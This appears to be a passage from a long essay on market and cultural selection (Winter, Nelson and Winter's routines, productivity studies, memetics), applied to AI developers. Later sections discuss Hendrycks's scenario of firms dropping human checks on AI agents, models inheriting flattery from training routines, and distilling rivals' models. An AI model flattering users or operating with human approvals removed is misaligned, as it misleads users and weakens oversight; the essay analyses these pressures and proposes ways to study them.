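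Sidney Winter asked in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) what would have to be true for Friedman's conclusion to follow. Firms' behaviour has to persist. If a shop sets its prices by tossing a coin every month, a good month doesn't make any pricing habit more common. Profitable firms also have to expand, because profits that an owner spends on personal luxuries don't change the industry. And some firms must already be maximizing profit, since selection can only favour the best of the methods that firms use.

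Winter also saw that markets test only what firms do in the conditions that arise. Two firms with different plans for a recession will do equally well until a recession comes. Similarly, a developer with a good plan for a rare AI disaster may earn the same profits for years as one with no plan.

### Two ways to measure selection

One method splits growth in an industry's productivity, usually its output per worker, into two parts, as the Price equation splits a rise in flattery. The "between" part, which corresponds to the equation's selection term, comes from more productive firms gaining a larger share of the industry. The "within" part comes from individual firms becoming more productive.

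The other method uses regression to measure how well a firm's productivity predicts its growth or survival. Some firms grow quickly in a given year while others shrink, and researchers calculate how much of this variation productivity accounts for. The result can range from 0%, where knowing a firm's productivity doesn't help predict its growth, to 100%, where it predicts growth exactly.

### Efficient firms earn more but hardly grow faster

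Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, applied both methods to Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees, using data from about 1990 to 2004. They compared each firm only with others in the same narrow industry, such as footwear or machine tools. They measured productivity as value added per employee, where value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services.

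Improvement within firms usually contributed more to productivity growth than shifts between firms did, though the results varied widely by industry. Bottazzi and colleagues found that firms' sales growth barely varied with their productivity, but more productive firms had higher profit margins. Productivity accounted for about 35% of the variation in margins in Italy and 42% in France, while margins accounted for only about 10% of the variation in growth in Italy and 7% in France.

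The share of variation in growth that productivity explains is less clear. Bottazzi and colleagues write that it was typically less than 5%, but the measure they report averages 12% in Italy and 13% in France. In the Italian meat industry, for example, the measure is 4.8%. They treat this as a share of the 22% of variation that their whole model explains, and conclude that productivity accounts for only 1% of the total. But by their own formula, 4.8% is already a share of all the variation, so the higher averages seem to be correct.

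Bottazzi and colleagues averaged each firm's figures over four or five years, in case efficient firms need more than a year to pull ahead. The link between productivity and growth became weaker, with productivity accounting for about 4% of the variation in growth. In about half of the industries, the link was not statistically significant.

These results fit one of Winter's conditions but not another. A firm's productivity in one year predicted its productivity in the next very well, so markets had a persistent trait to select, but profitable firms did not reliably expand.

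In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) extended the work to 36,144 manufacturers in four countries from 2000 to 2007. The table gives the figure for the median industry in each country. The last column compares firms' average growth in the later years with their average productivity in both the earlier and later years.

| Country | Part of productivity growth due to shifts between firms | Variation in yearly growth due to productivity | Variation in longer-run growth due to productivity |
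|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 19% | about 10% |
| Germany | −1% | 18% | about 15% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 14% | about 10% |
| United States | 9% | 15% | about 15% |

The negative figure for Germany means that in the median industry, less productive firms gained a slightly larger share of employment. Dosi and colleagues expected stronger selection in Britain and the United States, where governments regulate markets less, but did not find it. No industry had strong selection in all four countries. In textiles, shifts between firms accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France but reduced it in the other three countries.

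Almost all of the explanatory power in the yearly figures of 14% to 19% came from changes in a firm's productivity. Its productivity relative to its rivals explained almost nothing. For example, a bakery that improved from 50 loaves an hour to 60 would tend to grow that year, but one that had always made 100 would not. Most theories of market selection predict that the second bakery would steadily take customers from the first.

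Part of the link between sales growth and changes in productivity may be arithmetic. If a toy maker has a surprise hit and keeps the same staff, its sales and its value added per employee both jump that year, even though nobody is working more efficiently. Dosi and colleagues recognise that growth may raise productivity as well as result from it, and they expect any resulting error to make selection look stronger than it is.

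### New firms and survival

Established manufacturers may be unusually secure, so Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed American service and manufacturing firms from their founding in 2004 until 2011. The growth results, from 863 firms, were similar to those for established manufacturers. Productivity accounted for 19% to 21% of the variation in growth, nearly all of it through changes in productivity, while profit margins accounted for only about 1.4%.

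A firm's level of productivity mattered more for its survival than changes in its productivity did, as the theory predicts. In an average year, 9.1% of the least productive fifth of firms closed, compared with 4.3% of the most productive fifth. If firms stayed in the same fifth and these rates held for eight years, about 47% of the least productive firms and 70% of the most productive would still be open.

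Even so, productivity accounted for only about 6% of the variation in survival, and profit margins for less than 1%. About 29% of the firms that closed came from the most productive two fifths. Some owners may have closed a sound business because they had a better option, or kept a poor one because they liked running it. Dosi and colleagues also added the owners' characteristics, such as age, education and work experience, which accounted for about 11% of the variation, roughly twice as much as productivity.

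Studies that leave out closures and new firms can therefore miss part of the effect of selection. Hsieh and Klenow's *The Reallocation Myth* describes earlier work by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan on American manufacturing from 1977 to 1992. That work attributed 18% of productivity growth to shifts among existing firms or plants and 22% to new ones replacing those that closed. By this measure, selection accounted for 40% of growth, and improvement within existing firms or plants accounted for the other 60%.

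### Efficient at what?

All these studies might underestimate selection because they measure efficiency badly. They usually measure productivity as money earned per worker, which a firm can raise just by charging more.

Suppose a remote town's only concrete plant has old machinery but looks productive because it can charge high prices. A modern plant near a city makes twice as much concrete per worker, but competition forces it to charge less, so it may look no more productive than the old one. Anyone who compared only their revenues would conclude that efficiency doesn't matter, even if the modern plant survives only because it is efficient.

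In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries where they could observe prices and physical quantities separately. Prices tended to be lower at producers that made more with the same inputs, and higher at those that earned more revenue from the same inputs. Efficiency and strong demand each helped producers survive, but earlier studies had mixed the two effects together and so underestimated both. Markets select for profitability, not just efficiency, and profitability depends on what customers will pay as well as on production costs.

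This finding is a good reason to distrust low estimates based on revenue, but it does not fully explain them. If markets select for profitability, profitable firms should be more likely to grow and survive, yet profit margins predicted both even less well than productivity did. Margins are also an imperfect measure, since a supermarket with a 2% margin can earn far more than a jeweller with a 30% margin.

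Another possibility is that researchers are comparing firms that do not compete. Dosi and colleagues give the example of the car industry, where the Fiat 500, the Audi A4 and Ferrari's sports cars sell to different people. Ferrari may earn more per worker than Fiat without taking any of Fiat's customers. But if Fiat becomes more efficient, it may take customers from other makers of small cars. This would explain why changes in productivity predicted growth better than the level of productivity did.

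Some evidence supports this explanation. Dosi and colleagues cite a study of compact cars in Germany by Cantner, Krüger and Söllner, who measured each car's fitness by its price and four main features. Within this narrow market, the fitter cars gained market share. Selection may therefore be easier to find among products that customers choose between than among whole companies.

### Does the standard method hide reallocation?

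Economists have also criticised the method of splitting productivity growth into within and between parts. In *Exploring reallocation's apparent weak contribution to growth*, Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2014) object that it uses a plant's average output per worker in place of its marginal product, the output that one more worker would add.

In an invented example, two factories have ten workers each. Factory A makes 100 units per worker, but its machines are fully occupied, so losing one worker would reduce its output by only 20 units. Factory B makes 60 units per worker and has idle machines, so one more worker would add 50. If a worker moves from A to B, total output rises from 1,600 to 1,630 units, and output per worker across the two factories rises from 80 to 81.5.

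The rise of 1.5 units comes entirely from moving the worker. But the standard method counts the move as a loss of 2 units, because employment shifted towards the factory with the lower average. It attributes 3.5 units to improvement within the factories, although neither has improved its methods.

Nishida and colleagues tested the criticism on data from Chile, Colombia and Slovenia. In Chile and Colombia, the standard method showed that the movement of labour contributed little to growth or even reduced it. When they used marginal products instead, its contribution was positive in all three countries, and improvement within plants mattered less. *Are We Undercounting Reallocation's Contribution to Growth?*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, argues that the methods used in earlier research on India may also have understated reallocation's contribution. Researchers had been surprised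 to find that it was small after the government removed many barriers to reallocation.

Productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 2.2% a year between 1976 and 1996. *The Impact of Plant-Level Resource Reallocations and Technical Progress on US Macroeconomic Growth* attributes between 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points of that growth to the reallocation of resources among plants, using a method based on the value of what plants add to final demand.

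But these results do not show that markets strongly favour efficient firms. In the example, the worker moved to the factory with the lower output per worker, and total output rose because that factory had idle machines. Reallocation here means moving resources to wherever they add the most output, while selection means that firms with a certain trait grow relative to others because of that trait. An economy could have a lot of reallocation and very little selection.

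Hsieh and Klenow also reject the standard method, but they conclude that reallocation contributes less to growth than most economists think. In their basic model, firms sell different products, and an efficient firm hires until another worker would bring in no more revenue there than elsewhere. Moving more workers to it beyond that point would reduce total output. If reallocation were steadily making the economy more efficient, the gaps between firms in revenue per unit of input should shrink. In American manufacturing, these gaps grew between 1978 and 2007, and the data still showed no sign of improvement after correction for measurement error. Hsieh and Klenow think that workers do move to firms where they bring in more revenue, but that new shocks keep opening gaps.

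They also use the number of jobs that move to infer how much growth comes from creative destruction, in which a firm improves on another firm's product and takes over its market. In their simplest example, two firms each make two equally important products, and someone improves one of the products by 8%. If the rival makes the improvement, it takes over the product and the rival's share of all jobs rises by 26 percentage points, compared with a rise of only 2 points for the original maker if it makes the improvement itself. Most American firms that grow do so only modestly, which suggests that they are mainly improving their own products.

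Hsieh and Klenow estimate that creative destruction accounted for about 27% of American productivity growth from 1976 to 1986 and 19% from 2003 to 2013. These estimates depend on their model, because nobody directly observed which firm made each improvement. Hsieh and Klenow also acknowledge that firms may improve their products for fear of losing them to a rival. Competition would then cause much of the growth without any firm closing or shrinking, as the incentive account describes.

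### A poor predictor can still matter in the long run

A trait can spread through an industry even if it explains very little about which firms grow in a given year. Suppose half of the firms in an industry check their stock every day and grow by 3% a year on average, while the other half check every week and grow by 1%. Luck matters far more in any one year, typically moving a firm's growth rate about 20 percentage points above or below its group's average.

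The habit of daily checking then accounts for only about 0.25% of the variation in growth. But if an industry has many firms that start at the same size and keep their habits, the daily checkers' share of it will rise from 50% to about 64% after thirty years. In biology, too, small differences in fitness can transform a species over many generations.

Low percentages in the regressions therefore do not prove that selection is unimportant. The between part of productivity growth is a better guide, because luck unrelated to productivity tends to cancel out when researchers add up many firms. The between part was also small in most of the industries that Dosi and colleagues studied, though it is open to Nishida and colleagues' criticism.

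The example also depends on firms keeping the same habits for thirty years. AI developers are unlikely to do so, given how often they have revised even their safety frameworks.

### From manufacturers to AI developers

Selection among AI developers is harder to predict than selection among the firms in these studies. There are few leading developers, so one large contract or failed training run could change their ranking regardless of their traits. Many are young, and investors often fund their computers and staff for years before they make a profit.

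The closest evidence on AI developers comes from the high-tech firms in the start-up study by Dosi and colleagues. Productivity accounted for about 11% of the variation in these firms' growth, compared with 20% for other new firms. Productivity also mattered somewhat less in industries where a few large companies dominated sales. Both results suggest that selection for efficiency among AI developers would be weak, although the high-tech sample had only 152 firms, none of which built large language models.

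Dosi and colleagues suggest finance as one reason. An innovative firm may need years to finish a product, and outside funding lets it survive until then. This funding breaks the link between losses and closure that Friedman's argument depends on. But it may create another kind of selection, because investors choose which developers to fund. If they prefer developers that release models quickly, those developers will grow even if they waste money. If they worry about lawsuits, cautious developers may grow instead.

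Selection among AI models could also be much stronger than selection among the companies that make them. A car maker has to build a factory before it can double its sales, while a developer can run more copies of a popular model as soon as it has enough computing power. Customers also compare models more directly than they compare companies, much as car buyers compare one compact car with another.

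Bottazzi and colleagues think much of the selection among technologies happens inside firms, as managers adopt better processes and abandon worse ones. In AI, this would be the breeder setting Müller and colleagues describe, since managers decide which models to keep. The managers' decisions could still favour a harmful trait, but a regulator would know whose decisions to examine.

Markets that select weakly for efficiency may still select strongly for other traits. An AI developer could survive years of wasteful spending and then lose most of its business customers after leaking their data. The studies of productivity and profit do not establish how strongly customers favour flattery, speed or honesty, so researchers would have to measure selection for each trait separately.

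They are more relevant to Hendrycks's scenario of companies that drop their checks on AI to save money. Lower costs make a firm more efficient, but firms with very different levels of efficiency survive in the same market. In the four-country study, a British manufacturer one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as one equally far below it. Some of this gap must reflect differences between products, as with Ferrari and Fiat. Even so, if human checks added 5% to a developer's costs, that alone would be unlikely to drive it out of business.

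The scenario is more plausible if checks also make the product worse for customers. If an unchecked AI agent finishes a job in a minute, and a checked one has to wait until the next morning for a person to approve its work, customers may quickly switch to the unchecked one. The checked agent's developer would then lose business because of the delay, and might keep its customers by hiring more people to approve work.

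Efficient manufacturers in Italy and France earned clearly higher margins than less efficient ones, even though they hardly grew faster. If AI is similar, a developer that keeps its checks could survive with lower profits, but its managers would still have a reason to drop the checks, and the pressure to do so would come more from shareholders than from competitors.

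## Routines as the unit of selection in firms

Economists who find that productive firms survive more often still have to explain what those firms do differently and why their rivals don't copy it. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the best-known evolutionary answer in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that firms mostly follow routines, which are repeated ways of doing things, such as how a shop sets prices or how a factory trains new staff. A firm keeps its routines from year to year, and much of its know-how lies in them. When firms with a certain routine grow faster than the rest, more of the industry's activity follows that routine.

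### One round of the simulation

Nelson and Winter built this theory into a computer simulation. In the simulation, every firm makes the same product and uses one technique, which fixes how much labour and machinery it needs per unit of output. *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 1995) sets out the rules, which are easiest to follow with two invented firms.

Firms A and B each own machines worth $100 and make goods worth $50 a year. A's technique needs $30 of labour, so A earns $20, a 20% return on its machines. B's needs $38, so B earns $12, a 12% return.

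Each firm in this example pays a quarter of its profit to its owners and invests the rest in machines, which lose a tenth of their value each year. A therefore finishes the year with machines worth $105 (100 + 15 − 10) and B with machines worth $99 (100 + 9 − 10).

A does not look for a better technique, because firms in the simulation search only when their return falls below 16%. B does, by either local search or imitation, chosen at random. In local search, B looks for techniques that no firm uses yet, and is more likely to find one that resembles its own. In imitation, it looks at other firms' techniques, and is more likely to find one that produces a large share of the industry's output. If B finds A's technique, it estimates the return it would earn with it, possibly wrongly, and switches when the estimate is above 12%.

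New firms can also appear. A would-be firm that finds a technique with an expected return above 16% has a one-in-four chance of starting production. Wages depend on how much labour all the firms want to hire. If the firms' growth raises wages by a fifth, A's labour will cost $36 and its return will fall to 14%, so A will have to start searching too.

The simulation therefore combines selection with learning, and the Price equation can separate them. The average labour cost of $50 of goods fell from $34 at the start to $30 once B had copied A. A's growth accounts for about 12 cents of the fall, and B's imitation for the other $3.88. If B had never found A's technique and each firm had kept growing at its own rate, A's share of output would have taken about nineteen years to rise from half to three quarters.

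Firms in the simulation can learn new techniques but never change their rules for searching and investing. *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models* (Windrum 2004) describes a later version by Murat Yildizoglu in which some firms adjust their research budgets in response to their own and their rivals' results. These firms tended to take over the simulated industry, so selection can also favour firms that are better at learning.

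### Biology as a source of ideas

Nelson and Winter compared routines to genotypes, profitability to fitness, and market prices to the environment. Rice and Smart (2011), in *Interdisciplinary Modeling*, explain that Nelson and Winter meant this only as an analogy. They were willing to use any idea from biology that helped them understand the economy, and to change or drop any that didn't. For example, they dropped blind mutation because firms change their routines on purpose, often when they are in trouble. Their theory also allowed firms to keep and pass on what they had learned. Their position is more modest than that of Hodgson and Knudsen, who regard the shared principles as more than an analogy.

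The theory's mixture of selection and learning comes partly from its history, which Winter describes in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016). In his early work on Friedman's as-if argument, he chose rules for his imaginary firms for mathematical convenience, without worrying much about whether real firms followed them. Meanwhile, Richard Cyert and James March at the Carnegie Institute of Technology found that real companies relied mostly on standard procedures and local problem-solving to make decisions, but they did not work out what this meant for whole markets. When Winter reviewed their 1963 book, he suggested putting realistic firms into an evolutionary model.

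Nelson and Winter's theory is more believable than a theory of pure selection, but its success doesn't necessarily support selection. In the example of A and B, imitation accounted for 97% of the change. Anyone who cites the theory as support for selection among AI developers has to say which half of it applies.

### Matching American growth

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow published estimates of American growth in the first half of the twentieth century. Growth in machinery and other capital explained little of the rise in output per hour worked, and Solow attributed the rest to technical change. Nelson and Winter wanted to know whether their simulated firms could produce a similar history.

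They adjusted the simulation to resemble the American economy Solow studied and ran it 16 times, once for each combination of high and low values of four settings: how far afield firms searched, how often they imitated other firms, how much they paid in dividends, and how strongly their local search favoured saving labour. The simulated output, capital, labour and wages broadly resembled the real figures.

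The settings also affected the results. When firms searched further from their current technique, technology improved faster and large firms dominated the industry less. More imitation also made large firms less dominant, and higher dividends slowed technical change.

However, reproducing a history does not test a model whose makers tuned it to do so. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten points, whatever produced them. Windrum adds that conventional growth models, which have no selection, can reproduce the same data. Two later groups of evolutionary models both matched the same general facts about why some countries grow faster than others, even though their firms learned in very different ways. Few modellers checked whether small changes to their settings would alter the results, and one paper gave details of only a single run.

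Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, and Silverberg and Verspagen point out that economists no longer agreed on the facts that the simulation had been built to match. Somebody could also have used the slowdown to test the simulation, by fixing its settings using Solow's data and then checking whether it produced a similar slowdown.

Nelson and Winter concluded only that nobody could now dismiss evolutionary theory for failing to explain the growth of whole economies, and the match does support that. The objection also applies to their opponents. Winter complains that economists credit the standard theory with successes that a rival theory would have predicted just as well.

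### History-friendly models

In the late 1990s, Nelson and Winter joined Franco Malerba and Luigi Orsenigo in building what they called history-friendly models. The modellers take historians' explanation of how a particular industry developed and write the supposed causes into a simulation.

Their first model simulated the computer industry. Firms in the model build computers from transistors and later from microprocessors. They sell to large organizations, which want computing power, and to individuals, who want low prices. With suitable settings, one firm comes to dominate mainframes, as IBM did, but not personal computers. When the modellers changed some of the supposed causes, such as buyers' loyalty to a familiar brand, the simulated industry developed differently.

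These altered runs are an improvement because they could have ruled out buyer loyalty as the explanation, if a firm like IBM had emerged without it. But they can only show that the explanation is consistent. The modellers already knew the industry's history when they decided what to include, and somebody with a different explanation might have built a model that fitted just as well. A model built for computers would be more impressive if it also predicted the history of an industry that its makers had not yet studied.

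Even a convincing match would provide little evidence about selection among routines. According to Windrum, the computer model extends Nelson and Winter's original method but largely abandons the open-ended search and selection that their first simulation relied on.

### Finding a routine in a real firm

Researchers testing the theory on real firms have to identify a routine independently of whether it succeeds. Winter distinguishes a nominal routine, the procedure as prescribed, from what people repeatedly do. A hospital may instruct nurses in its handbook to check each patient's name twice, while on busy nights they check it once. Researchers need to study what the nurses do, because the handbook records only the nominal routine.

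Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected in 2005 that explanations based on routines neglect the individuals who carry them out. Winter replies that routines are built from individual habits and skills, and cites a 1994 experiment in which Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan had pairs of people play the same card game many times. The pairs became faster and settled into fixed sequences of moves, which they sometimes followed even when a better move was available. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that groups store routines in procedural memory, the memory people use to ride a bicycle. This would help explain why routines last long enough for selection to act on them, though a company is much more complicated than two people playing cards.

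*Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) studied an American franchise chain that sells photocopying, office supplies and business services, and that had written down what its outlets should do. The chain recommends 12 products and a share of revenue for each, from 36% for the most important to 2% for the least. The gap between these shares and an outlet's actual sales measures how far the outlet departs from the recommended business.

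MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* gives figures from a 2007 version of the study. Nearly 2,500 outlets opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 of them closed during that period, after an average of 3.4 years. Outlets were twice as likely to fail if their product mix was one standard deviation away from the recommended one, or if the share of their revenue from products not on the list was one standard deviation larger than usual. The researchers controlled for each outlet's size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors.

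The result could easily have gone the other way, since many managers believe that outlets do better when they adapt to local customers. But there are other possible explanations:

- An outlet's sales might differ from the recommended mix just because its customers were unusual. The outlets that differed most also tended to sell products that were not on the list, however, which suggests that their owners had chosen to depart from it.
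- Owners of failing outlets might have tried new products out of desperation, in which case failure caused the deviation. Allowing for past growth makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.
- The researchers had no data on costs, so they could not tell whether some deviation made the surviving outlets more profitable.

Product mix is also a result of an outlet's routines rather than a routine itself. Changing it may have disrupted other things, such as how the outlet hired and trained staff.

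Despite these problems, the study adds to an explanation based on incentives. The owners wanted their outlets to succeed and knew their local customers, so we would expect their changes to help. If the changes hurt instead, it was probably because nobody knew exactly which parts of the recommended business made it work. The faithful outlets would then be like bakers who open early out of habit, without realizing that it keeps them in business.

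Selection had little effect on the chain as a whole, though, because only about 4.5% of the outlets closed. Even if those outlets had deviated from the recommended mix by a full standard deviation more than average, losing them would have moved the average of the rest only about a twentieth of a standard deviation closer to it. The chain also trained new owners to follow the mix, which probably did much more to keep its outlets alike.

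### Routines at AI developers

An AI developer has routines too. One is how it evaluates a model before release, including which tests staff run, how long the tests take and who can stop the release. Another is its training recipe, the sequence of data preparation, training and checks that produces a finished model. A third is its deployment procedure, such as offering a new model to 1% of users before everyone else.

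Routines can explain how a trait persists across models that share no weights. When successive models flatter users because the same people rated their answers, the developer has carried over its training routine, and the models have inherited nothing from each other.

Winter's distinction between prescribed and actual behaviour matters here because outsiders mostly see the prescriptions. If a developer's safety framework calls for two weeks of testing, but staff have spent four days testing each of the last three models, the developer's routine is four days. Researchers would need internal records or interviews to find this out.

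Regulators would need to know whether short testing periods spread because the developers that use them grow faster or because other developers copy the practice. If it spreads by copying, regulators would have to address all developers at once, for example by requiring everyone to test for two weeks.

### Copying a trait from a rival

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They can also use it to copy a rival's model, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models.

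Distillation can spread a trait without the chatbot it came from growing. Suppose an American chatbot has 60% of a market and expresses uncertainty in 40% of its answers, while a Chinese rival has the other 40% of the market and expresses uncertainty in 10% of its answers. The rival then trains on the American chatbot's outputs, which raises its rate to 30%, and wins enough users to split the market equally.

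The average rate of admitting doubt rises from 28% to 35%. With each developer's lineage as the unit, the selection term is −3 points, because the chatbot that admitted doubt more often lost users. The transmission term is +10 points, because the rival learned to admit doubt. The average therefore rises even though users favour the less candid chatbot.

This is imitation as in Nelson and Winter's simulation, where firms are also more likely to copy a widely used technique. But B copied A's whole technique, while a developer that distils a model copies only what appears in the model's outputs. It does not acquire the original developer's tests, monitoring or reasons for training the model in a particular way. The franchise study suggests that leaving out part of a successful business can harm the copy when nobody knows which parts matter. Distillation differs because a developer can test the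 copied model directly and correct the faults it finds. The danger is greater for faults that are hard to find, such as a rare failure that the original developer's monitoring would have caught.

### What a study of AI routines would need

Scholz and Reydon want worked examples, and they also complain that supporters of generalized Darwinism rarely specify what they are trying to explain, which could be how quickly organizations change, why there are so many kinds, or why they suit their surroundings. The franchise researchers asked a narrower question, whether outlets that depart from a recommended business are more likely to close. They could answer it because they had a written standard, a way to measure departures from it, thousands of comparable outlets and a record of closures.

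There are too few leading AI developers for a similar study, but thousands of companies use AI agents built by the same supplier. Suppose the supplier recommends that a person approve every payment above $1,000. Researchers could use the agents' logs to measure how often each company follows this advice, then track for three years which companies grow, which close and which stop using the agents. They would have to choose the measure of success before seeing the results, and adjust for each company's size and earlier growth.

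They would also have to ask the companies that dropped the approvals when they did so and whom they were copying. Hendrycks's scenario implies that companies that drop their checks will take business from those that keep them. If approvals became rarer even though the companies that kept them grew as fast as those that dropped them, the cause would be imitation or cost-cutting. If companies without approvals closed more often, as the franchise outlets that departed from the recommended mix did, selection would be favouring human oversight.

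## Memes as the unit of selection in culture

In Nelson and Winter's theory, firms inherit routines. Richard Dawkins had already proposed a similar unit for all of culture in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which explains evolution as competition among genes. He suggested that tunes, ideas, catch-phrases and fashions also compete, because people copy some of them more than others. He called these units memes, and their study became known as memetics. The psychologist Andrew Whiten reviewed the field in *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results* (2001) and concluded, as the title says, that it had attracted plenty of attention but produced few results.

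### What memetics claimed

A meme is a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind by copying. In *Gene and Meme* (2018), the psychologist Susan Blackmore defines it as "that which is imitated". Memeticists described cultural change as change in how common each meme is. If 1,000 people know a joke this month and 3,000 know it next month, the joke has become three times as common. It may have spread at the expense of other jokes, since people have limited attention and memory.

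The distinctive claim of memetics was that a meme can spread without doing its carriers any good. Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied this idea to religion. Blackmore went further in *The Meme Machine* (1999), treating human beings as machines for copying memes as well as genes. In *Memetics does provide a useful way*, she describes language, music and technology as parasites that evolved for their own sake, though they often became helpful. Hendrycks follows the same logic when he defines selfish behaviour as whatever helps an agent's own information to spread.

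### The end of the journal

The online *Journal of Memetics* opened in 1997 and closed in 2005 for lack of good submissions. In *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (2020), Radim Chvaja counts only 41 original studies in the journal. Kate Distin, who had defended memes in a 2005 book, kept the word "meme" out of the main text of her next book because she thought it would put readers off.

Bruce Edmonds, one of the journal's editors, had anticipated the trouble in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002). He asked his colleagues for one conclusive case study, a theory of when a memetic model works better than an ordinary one, and a simulation in which memes emerge without the programmer building them in. In the last issue, he concluded that the analogy between genes and memes had produced no substantive results. *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?*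 (2015) quotes him at length. Edmonds thought evolutionary models of communication would continue under other names, and that only the close analogy with genes had failed. He also warned that people may be able to describe something in a framework's terms even if it has none of the properties that matter.

Tim Tyler, a defender of memetics, objected to Edmonds's main evidence, a graph in which mentions of memetics on Google Scholar peaked in 2001. Tyler repeated the search in 2008 and found that mentions had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. Edmonds had apparently searched before Google indexed the latest papers. Tyler seems to be right about the graph, but a rise in mentions doesn't show that memetics explains anything.

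### Why memetics stalled

Critics have proposed four causes: memeticists never agreed on a unit, people copy culture too loosely, memeticists inferred a meme's fitness from its spread, and they predicted nothing that rival accounts did not. Chain letters are a good test of all four. A chain letter promises luck to people who copy it and threatens misfortune to those who don't. Goodenough and Dawkins used one as an example of a meme in *The 'St Jude' mind virus* (1994). VanArsdale estimates in *Chain Letter Evolution* (1998) that billions of luck letters circulated in the century after 1900.

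Memeticists disagreed about what counts as a meme. According to Chvaja, Robert Aunger took memes to be electrical states of neurons, while William Benzon took them to be physical things such as pots, knives and written words. For Aaron Lynch, the memory of an earthquake was a meme in somebody who heard about it on the news, but not in somebody who felt the ground shake. VanArsdale could still compare more than 900 dated chain letters without deciding whether the meme was the ink or the reader's state of mind. Blackmore similarly notes that Darwin developed his theory without knowing about genes. The lack of an agreed unit is a bigger problem when there are no written copies to count, as with a belief in luck. Chvaja thinks it also did harm indirectly, because memeticists felt they needed a counterpart to the gene and spent their time looking for one when they could have been testing hypotheses.

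Loose copying can stop selection altogether. Suppose a new sentence makes a chain letter produce 20% more copies than its rivals, whose numbers stay level. If 5% of copyists leave the sentence out, letters that contain it still multiply by 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14 each round. If 30% leave it out, letters that contain it multiply by 0.84 and dwindle, even though the sentence is just as persuasive. Chain letters are copied more faithfully than most culture, especially after photocopiers became common. Claidière and colleagues point out that an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to taste from the start, and that a child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to work out its meaning. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) concludes that the balance between copying and transformation depends on the kind of information.

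Inferring fitness from spread is hard even for chain letters. VanArsdale found that the descendants of a single letter with some innovation repeatedly replaced all similar letters within a few years. Luck alone probably can't explain this. VanArsdale estimates that the letters went through more than 4,000 rounds of copying. If that took a century, there were roughly 40 rounds a year, or perhaps 200 in a few years. With thousands of equally good letters in circulation, the descendants of one would usually need thousands of rounds to replace the rest by chance. But the speed does not show which sentence was responsible, because everything else in the winning letter spread with it. Finding out would require posting a thousand letters with the new sentence and a thousand without it, then counting the copies.

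Edmonds compared a bus timetable with a nursery rhyme to explain when memetics might predict something new. A person may tell a friend which bus goes to central Manchester, but people who need to be sure will check the timetable, so the information lasts because it is true and useful. A nursery rhyme may last mainly because children remember it easily, even if other rhythmic words would send them to sleep just as well. Memetics has something to offer only in cases like the nursery rhyme.

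Chain letters seem to be memes that spread without benefiting the people who copy them, since copying takes time and stamps and brings no luck. A psychologist could still predict, without mentioning memes, that people will copy a letter that threatens them. However, VanArsdale reports that copying errors and offhand comments, as well as calculated changes, helped some letters outcompete others. If so, selection built up features that nobody had planned, which a psychologist would not predict from people's motives.

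Memetics can therefore explain something about chain letters. But its supporters mostly wanted to explain religion and consciousness, where they had no dated copies to compare and could not measure how accurately people had copied anything.

### Measuring how people copy

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson also borrowed from population genetics in the 1970s, and their programme still produces research. Chvaja attributes the difference to their starting point. They built mathematical models of when it helps to learn from other people and whom to learn from, rather than looking for a cultural gene. A trait in these models could be any habit or belief that one person picks up from another.

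The models produced testable rules, including that people copy whoever is most successful and that they copy whatever is most common. Chvaja describes a 2008 experiment by Richard McElreath and colleagues in which participants copied the more successful people when they could see how well others had done. When the others had done equally well on average, participants copied the more common strategy.

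A later experiment, *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested whether some kinds of content survive retelling better than others. It had 1,080 British participants retell short stories in chains of three, with 120 chains each for negative, disgusting and threatening content. Half of the chains received a neutral version of the story that differed in one detail. For example, both versions of the disgust story described an outbreak of an infectious disease in a hospital, but only the disgusting version included contaminated faeces as the cause.

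The negative and threatening versions survived retelling better than the neutral ones, but the disgusting version did not. This does not fit well with Eriksson and Coultas's finding that disgust helps stories spread. When a second experiment asked people only whether they would share the stories online, negative content still had an advantage, but threatening content did not. A theory that gave each story a single fitness could not explain this difference between retelling and sharing.

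Researchers can also compare the strength of different rules. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021), Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues had people listen to a creation story in a high-prestige or a low-prestige regional accent. The accent affected what listeners remembered, but several kinds of content, such as information about social relationships and survival, mattered more.

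These experiments supply some of what Sober found missing from Darwinian models of culture, the reasons one trait spreads faster than another. The reasons come from psychology, and the models show what happens when many people act on them. Some results also limit what the theory can explain. Boyd, Richerson and Joseph Soltis estimated from Papua New Guinea records that customs take 500 to 1,000 years to spread when groups that have them outlast groups that don't, so this process cannot explain a custom that took over within a lifetime.

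Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists accept it, not by whether it is correct. The experiments, in which three strangers retold a paragraph online, are also very different from the spread of a religion or a language. But their results could have contradicted the models, and few claims in memetics were ever tested in a way that could have contradicted them.

### Chains of language models

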